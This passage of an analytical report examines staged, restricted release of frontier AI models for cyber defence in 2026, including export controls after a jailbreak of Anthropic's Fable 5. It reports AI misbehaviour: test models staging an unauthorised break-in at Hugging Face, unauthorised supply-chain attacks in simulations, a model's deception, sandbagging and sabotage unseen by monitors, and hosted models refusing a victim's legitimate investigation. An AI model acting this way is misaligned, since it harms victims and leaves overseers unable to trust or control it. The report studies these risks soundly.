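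That is not enough to justify a release. If defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for attackers, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Release can also help attackers more if the AI model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Petty criminals also gain almost the whole capability from a public release, because they seldom have any substitute.

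If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restricting this one does not reduce what the state can do. Restriction may still be worthwhile, but only if it prevents enough misuse by others and enough lasting harm to outweigh the protection defenders lose.

### The chance of deploying protection in time

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a real advantage only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. Commey derives the chance of success as:

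m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers found a substitute if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders take two years on average, so m = 0.5, and attackers take three months, so s = 4. With a one-year window, the first part is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second is 98.9%. Multiplying them gives about 11%.

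| | m | s | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11.0% |
| Window twice as long | 0.5 | 4 | 2 years | 11.1% |
| Attackers take twice as long | 0.5 | 2 | 1 year | 18.4% |
| Defenders work twice as fast | 1 | 4 | 1 year | 19.9% |

A longer window barely helps here, because attackers will almost certainly have a substitute within the year. Even with an endless window, defenders would succeed only one time in nine. Their odds are better than even only if they deploy faster than attackers find substitutes, however long the lab waits.

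Commey's more favourable baseline assumes that the selected defenders need less than five months on average (m = 2.5), which gives a 58% chance of success within 168 days. Open-source projects have been slower: by November, they had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Glasswing had reported to them, which suggests a rate of roughly 0.4 a year if the reports arrived steadily. At that rate, the chance falls to 14%, before counting the time users take to install the patches.

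### Why each release policy can win

Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. The comparison includes misuse, protection, other benefits and irreversible losses. Commey assumes that safeguards on open weights deter only less skilled people.

In the baseline case, a window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and nearly unrestricted weights score −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit.

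Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. They also depend heavily on the range Commey allowed for each assumption. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

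How often controlled access won depended more on the assumed amount of petty misuse than on how quickly attackers could turn to substitutes. It won 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest attacker substitution to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest.

The baseline also gives openness a large advantage in ordinary benefits such as privacy, competition and local control. It assigns open weights with safeguards 0.34 units a year and controlled access 0.08. If all four policies brought the same ordinary benefits, controlled access would score best at the baseline. Anyone using these results to argue for open weights therefore also has to show that the extra benefits are that large.

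### How liability affects the head start

Early access does not guarantee that defenders will hurry. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. The bank's liability, meaning how much of the harm it has to pay for, determines how hard it works before the attacker gets access.

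Making the bank liable for all the harm from a breach leads it to take all of that harm into account, but can leave society worse off than partial liability. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will also search for them faster. Suppose the bank spends $5 million more on defence under full liability than under partial liability. If the attacker did not react, this would prevent $8 million of expected harm. If the attacker speeds up and the extra spending prevents only $3 million, society is $2 million worse off than under partial liability.

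A longer window weakens this objection to full liability, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker gets access. Gans finds that the best level of liability stays the same or rises as the window gets longer, and that full liability is best if the window is long enough. But a longer window also delays access for other people who would benefit from the AI model. When wider access is valuable enough, a shorter window with partial liability can be better.

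Gans derives these results for a bank that starts with few flaws, so they may not apply to a company with a large backlog of them. He also finds that the case for staged access gets stronger when both sides get better at searching, but the window does not necessarily need to be longer. A lab therefore should not assume that each more capable AI model needs a longer delay than the last.

### Where the three models differ

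| | Landolt and colleagues | Commey | Gans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' substitutes | None during the window, only the previous AI model | Attackers may find one at any time | None, since the attacker is excluded until the window ends |
| Defenders covered | One defender who stands for all | A selected group with about half the reach of an open release | One bank |
| Defenders' effort | As fast as their abilities allow | A fixed average speed | Depends on liability |
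| Cost of delay | An assumed amount per week | An assumed amount per year, plus lost benefits | The value of wider access |

The length of the window depends most on assumptions about substitutes. Landolt and colleagues can justify 24 weeks because the attacker in their model has to wait that long. If a comparable AI model became available after eight weeks, the remaining 16 would add further losses from delay but little extra protection. Coverage is a separate problem, since even a long window may not help users whose software makers were never given early access.

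### When the lab's interest differs from the public's

A lab decides how long to restrict its AI model, but other people bear most of the harm from a bad decision. Landolt and colleagues note that a lab may choose too short a window because it counts its own cost of delay. They make a generous assumption about the lab by giving defenders' welfare full weight in their calculation. A 24-week window gives defenders 3.48 units of benefit and costs the lab 1.2 units. A lab that gave defenders' welfare less than about a third of full weight would prefer immediate release to waiting 24 weeks, though it might still accept a shorter window.

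Commey points out that a lab can also gain from restriction. Hosted access brings in subscriptions and data on how people use the AI model, and it keeps customers dependent on the provider. The lab keeps these gains even if attackers already have a substitute and the restriction protects nobody. It may then restrict access for too long, because the lost protection harms excluded defenders rather than the lab.

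Companies that publish weights have commercial motives too. An open model can attract developers or undercut a rival's paid product, while the victims of misuse bear the damage. Neither publishing nor withholding weights is good evidence that a company has put the public first. An outside reviewer would need to assess the security benefit separately from the company's revenue.

### Evidence from a real head start

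*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records to compare 13 companies and organisations with early access, including Anthropic and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. After Glasswing began, those with access disclosed about 120% more flaws in their own products relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times.

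This is good evidence that early access helped large software makers find flaws, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison is statistically weaker and ends in May, before Anthropic gave more organisations access.

Software makers did not become noticeably slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative. Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But he could study only flaws that makers had fixed and disclosed. In May Anthropic's partners had thousands of serious findings that were not yet public, so a backlog could exist without appearing in his data. He also could not see whether users installed the patches.

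The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, and the share falls whenever firms disclose more flaws that nobody attacks. The result suggests that the extra disclosures gave attackers few new opportunities, at least at first.

Glasswing also affected people who had no access. Outside researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This gave some protection to companies Anthropic had not chosen, a benefit that none of the three models includes.

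Mosk's results roughly compare giving the AI model Mythos Preview to some defenders with giving it to nobody. Attackers lacked the model in both groups he compared, so the results cannot settle whether a head start is better than immediate public release.

### What nobody has measured

Commey identifies six quantities that a lab would need to know before it could choose a release policy with confidence:

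- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different defenders take to get one legally, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much protection additional defenders would produce, and whether the same capability is cheaper to use for attack or defence
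- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data on their own machines

Landolt and colleagues add the losses from delay, but they found no public data on them. Gans's argument also depends on how much attackers speed up when they expect better defence.

The lag between closed and open AI models is a poor stand-in for the first quantity, because it compares only release dates.

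Commey recommends ending the window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and a certain number of protected systems, and reviewing the decision if someone publishes comparable weights or defenders fail to deploy what they promised. This would suit defenders already working as fast as they can. But Arora and his co-authors' result suggests that some software makers would take longer if missing a milestone gave them more time, so a lab using milestones should also set a final date.

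## June 2026: the US government restricts who may use new models

Landolt, Commey and Gans all assume that an AI lab decides who may use its model and when. In June 2026 the US government took over part of that decision. It barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models for everyone. Two weeks later the government approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model.

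### The executive order of 2 June

At the start of June, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which AI companies could offer the government early access to their most capable models. The director of the NSA would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Companies and officials would then choose together the "trusted partners" who would get a model next.

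Under the order, the review of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports instead described the 30 days as coming before public release. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials wanted 14. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

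One clause of the order says that its section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the clause left the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports unchanged. Ten days after the order, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. Critics called this a licensing system by another name, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

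### Two models withdrawn in one evening

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) blocked most security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026),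 the company now needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A few Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
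| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations | About 20 customers |
| 9 July | Public | Approved US organisations | Public |

The limit on foreigners ended up applying to everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter therefore covered a French engineer in Seattle as well as a user in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not rely on internet addresses to identify foreigners, because an address shows roughly where someone is but not their nationality.

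The 1990s rules on exporting encryption also affected Americans, but software companies could still sell versions with strong encryption in the United States.

Total withdrawal was easier to avoid for Mythos 5, because its few partners were known organisations that could probably have worked out within days which of their staff were American. On 26 June Lutnick chose a simpler solution, exempting a list of approved institutions and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of institutions at more than 100. For a few days, Mythos 5 was back in use despite having fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which the public still could not use.

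### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require a single company to get a licence for particular exports without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

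The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights, as a controlled item, or the use of a hosted model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that customers abroad could use software over the internet without a licence, provided they did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power to control such access.

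The government could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Engineers can also sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

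In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the legal authority was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. But this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

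### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, who co-chaired a council of presidential advisers, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He said a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking ability of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down. Sacks said they imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

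He had a point, because Anthropic had spent two months explaining why the public should not have a model like Mythos, and now only safeguards kept the public from having one. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. An official who did not know whether Amazon had found the beginnings of such a jailbreak could reasonably want Fable offline while experts checked.

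Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It says the flaws were simple and already known, and that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence. In later tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

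Those were Anthropic's own tests, but outside experts who saw the evidence broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts designed for defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the findings and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Stamos was not neutral, since he organised an open letter against the restrictions. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

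Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor reported that the White House suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned it when they discussed the jailbreak.

The order was a poor response to both criminal misuse and foreign spying. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, every American would have kept access to Fable with the problem unfixed, while some of the engineers needed to fix it might have lost access. If the danger was Chinese or Russian intelligence, there was little reason to cut off ordinary users in allied countries, such as a Canadian hospital. Anthropic already blocked use from inside China, and a spy agency could probably have found an American to open an account. The order also did not cover other models with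 the same ability.

The eventual remedy restricted a capability rather than who could use the model. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. This dealt with the reported problem for users of any nationality. The technique added so little that Anthropic could probably have kept Fable online while building the classifier.

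### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol. At the government's request, it offered the model to only about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that the company told the government which customers were taking part, but O'Brien reports that the administration had to approve them.

OpenAI objected to this becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It did not object to gradual release itself. In OpenAI's tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI admitted that tests cannot cover every way people might combine the model with other tools, and gave that as a reason for releasing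 it in phases.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process a "collaborative back and forth" and said companies that wanted to make powerful models broadly available needed to be confident in their safety claims.

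This was a better way to restrict a model than the one used on Anthropic, since nobody lost a tool they already had. But it was voluntary only in a limited sense, because OpenAI had just watched the government force its main rival's best models offline. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

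### Who paid for the shutdown

Anthropic switched both models off within hours and could switch them back on just as easily. Mythos 5 was unavailable for two weeks and Fable 5 for 19 days. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have recalled them in response to Lutnick's letter.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and few could have built much on Fable in the three days they had it. The same order a year later would have broken many more products. Defenders who had Mythos 5 lost two weeks in which they could have used it to search for flaws, so some flaws may have stayed open longer.

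The longer a shutdown lasts, the more harm it must prevent to be worthwhile. Suppose users lose 1 unit of benefit for each day of a shutdown, and there is a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious. A two-day pause for testing is worthwhile if it would prevent at least 40 units of harm in the serious case, while a 19-day shutdown would have to prevent at least 380. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and the government should not have needed weeks to check this.

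Foreign customers had more lasting reasons to worry. Anthropic had given about 200 institutions in 15 countries access to the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), but the exemptions of 26 June were for US organisations. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

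The legal scholar Christakis (2026) rejects that description in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been disproportionate but was not a deliberate move against allies. He is probably right about the motive, but a foreign bank choosing a model to rely on has to plan for losing access whatever the reason. Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, become more attractive to such a customer because nobody can withdraw them.

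William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own technology, as he says happened with encryption, satellites and semiconductors. He thinks loose controls also fail, because products sold worldwide end up in China and Russia.

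Some restrictions remained after Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though the company says it will try to reduce this. Mythos 5 was still limited to US organisations in early July, while Anthropic discussed with the government which other partners to admit. Lutnick had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. He could reimpose them if the company broke those commitments or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

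### What evidence did the government publish?

The government appears to have published no technical evidence for the order. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent him twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the test results behind the decision, and asked whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted.

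Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require it. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness was supposed to justify the order.

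Part of the difficulty was that the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on the others, because asking a model to fix the flaws in some code takes little skill. The proposal does not yet settle how to combine the scores, and Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own case look mild.

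Officials may have had classified evidence that would change this assessment. But they could have published how Fable compared with other models, as CAISI did for Kimi K3 in July, without revealing the details of the jailbreak.

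## Autumn 2026: four models restricted, shelved or delayed

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Between September and November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic themselves chose to restrict, shelve or delay four models. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra for selected users, then shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Google let security teams use Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before the public, and Anthropic postponed its latest model by at least six weeks.

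| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Latest model (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of news | 1 September | 28 September | 30 September | 30 November |
| What the company withheld | Advanced hacking abilities, such as writing exploits | The whole model | The whole model | The whole model |
| From whom | Everyone except a small group of testers | The public | Everyone except Google staff and more than 650 vetted organisations | The public and, in part, its own employees |
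| Evidence | Working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | Poor results in alignment tests | Strong general abilities and unfinished safeguards | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard |
| Condition for lifting the limit | OpenAI is confident that wider access will help defenders without too much misuse | None, because OpenAI dropped the release | Google is satisfied after more testing | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress by January |
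| What happened next | The public got the model without these abilities on 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Developers and paying subscribers got it on 13 October | Still withheld in early December |

OpenAI gave detailed evidence for restricting GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of the answers. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two unreported flaws.

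In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer after its browser opened a web page. The attack had to escape the browser's sandbox, which Anthropic's Firefox test of Mythos Preview had left out.

Google gave more general reasons. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that the company was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google would widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. Outsiders cannot check this condition. Google took 13 days to meet it, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the wider release.

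The extra risk of releasing Argon sooner may have been small. On one test of long software projects it scored 77.9%, compared with 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, both of which the public could already use. But the test did not measure hacking ability, and the extra risk would have been small only if Argon's safeguards were as good as those of the other two models.

Less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the same series, at about the same time.

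### What users might do and what the model might do

A company may hold back a model because people might misuse it, or because the model might do harm that nobody asked for. Google cited mainly misuse when it restricted Argon, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for the second reason. Both reasons applied to GPT-6 Astra.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that the company had paused general release because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited employees' use of a model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Johnson treats these as two limits on the same model, although Amodei's wording could refer to more than one.

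Keeping a model inside the company is a good defence against misuse, because only employees, whom the company knows and can monitor, can send it requests. The remaining dangers are theft of the model and a malicious insider.

Withholding a model from customers is a much weaker defence against the model's own behaviour than against misuse. A model can do harm without customers if it has tools and a route to other computers, which developers often provide during training and testing.

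AI models that OpenAI was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had never released, carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. It had switched off its usual production safeguards for the test, as Fried (2026) explains in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. OpenAI later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack, which would mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was more dangerous inside the company than in customers' hands.

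OpenAI responded by containing its models during development too. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated its systems better and added monitoring. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a new version had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before it became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Monitors watched all of the model's work that involved tools, and alerted people who could stop it.

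Anthropic's limit on employees follows the same reasoning. Google, by contrast, let thousands of its employees use Argon while the public waited, and its internal teams had a version without the usual limits on hacking. They used Argon's agents for large engineering jobs, such as rewriting the core of an operating system in a safer programming language. Separate monitors read the model's reasoning and could stop it if it went beyond what a user intended. But if those monitors had missed something, delaying the public release by two weeks would have done little to limit the damage.

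AI companies use their best models to write code and do research, including safety research, so limiting employees' access to a model hinders that work. The limit is easier to justify when the company uses the time to fix a known problem, as Anthropic said it was doing.

### How good was the evidence about the models' behaviour?

Finding out what a model might do unasked is harder than measuring its skill. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest hacking tasks from the test that had led to the attack, and left surrounding systems open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

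On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that other people rely on, as the hackers behind NotPetya did.

Both results can be right because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI had designed its bait around an incident it already knew about. It had revised the system card on 9 September to say that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

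Astra's abilities also make a clean test result less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI mostly instructed the model to do these things, so the results show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. But a company that relies on those monitors to contain Astra has less reason to trust them than it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

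### How a company withholds one ability

OpenAI used several layers of protection to keep Astra's strongest hacking abilities from the public. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers look for misuse that the model fails to refuse, and some of them examine activity inside the model as well as the text. OpenAI also reviews use afterwards and acts against people it catches misusing the model. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. At launch, the public version would review code for security flaws but would not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

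Trusted-user programmes relax these limits for people the company has approved. OpenAI first gave full access to a small group of "alpha testers", which included the US government and companies already in its trusted-access programme for security work. It declined to name them, and planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Google's version is the Fairwind Program, which opened in early September with a smaller model. By the end of the month it had more than 650 member organisations, which then received Argon without its hacking safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders it prioritises. This is a better spread than Project Glasswing had at its launch, when its named partners were mostly large American companies, although two of those partners, CrowdStrike and Palo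 Alto Networks, are also members of Fairwind. Google planned to add hundreds more organisations in October, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

A company that checks identities knows who is responsible for an account, but not what each employee of an approved organisation will do or whether someone has stolen a password. It therefore still needs to monitor approved users and be ready to cut them off.

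The safeguards for everyone else are also imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol may also be smaller in practice. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the test's fixed set of trick prompts specifically to beat GPT models, so older GPT models were likely to do badly.

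### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

OpenAI told customers to expect more interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted. Its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might have to review the flagged action before continuing, while for a business using the model through the API, the task would stop.

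Long tasks are the most likely to be interrupted by mistake. If a monitor wrongly stopped the model at one check in a thousand, a short task with 20 checks would have a 2% chance of being interrupted, and a task with 500 checks would have a 39% chance. A company that leaves the model working overnight could find it unreliable at an error rate that hardly anyone notices in a chat.

OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But it ran those tests without the outer safeguards, so they don't measure how often the classifiers and monitors interrupt real customers. The 91.5% refusal rate doesn't measure this either, because it covers only harmful requests, and a model that refused every request would score 100%.

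The restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent some legitimate security work, but one of its researchers, Fouad Matin, said that without safeguards the same abilities "could also make attackers more effective". Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when hosted models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, refused to help it investigate the break-in. Daybreak Blue might help the next victim avoid this, but only if the company has joined before it needs help.

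### Caution or commercial interest?

Critics suspect that AI companies restrict their models because it is good for business. OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, and selling it is a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. An ability that only approved customers can use is easier to sell at a high price. Google opened Fairwind to government agencies, security partners and "a trusted group of Google Cloud customers", according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

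Google might also have wanted more time for ordinary reasons. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, recalls that Google's chief executive had promised a major model for June, which never appeared. Bloomberg reported that some employees found Argon's performance disappointing, a report Google called inaccurate. A phased release would be a convenient way to present an unfinished product. But Argon led on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's own charts, and Google could hardly have fixed a weak model in 13 days.

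A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai makes a broader charge against Anthropic, arguing that the company has built "an AI safety narrative that reinforces its market position", partly through its public limits on military uses of its models. In June, Anthropic proposed a way for the whole industry to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of the proposal, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down", and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

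Amodei responds to some of this in his November essay. He calls the delays costly and says Anthropic aims to succeed by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", so that market pressure leads competitors to follow. Johnson also reads the essay as a sign that Anthropic will not stand by while rivals overtake it. That limits how much restraint customers and governments can expect from the company alone.

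A company that cared only about this quarter's revenue would probably not give up six weeks or more of sales, but doing so may earn it a reputation that is worth more later. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the critics' charge least well. OpenAI had no premium version to sell to approved customers, and announcing that its new model had failed alignment tests was bad publicity. Caution still served OpenAI's interests, though, since businesses do not want to pay for an agent that deceives them.

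### Could outsiders change a decision?

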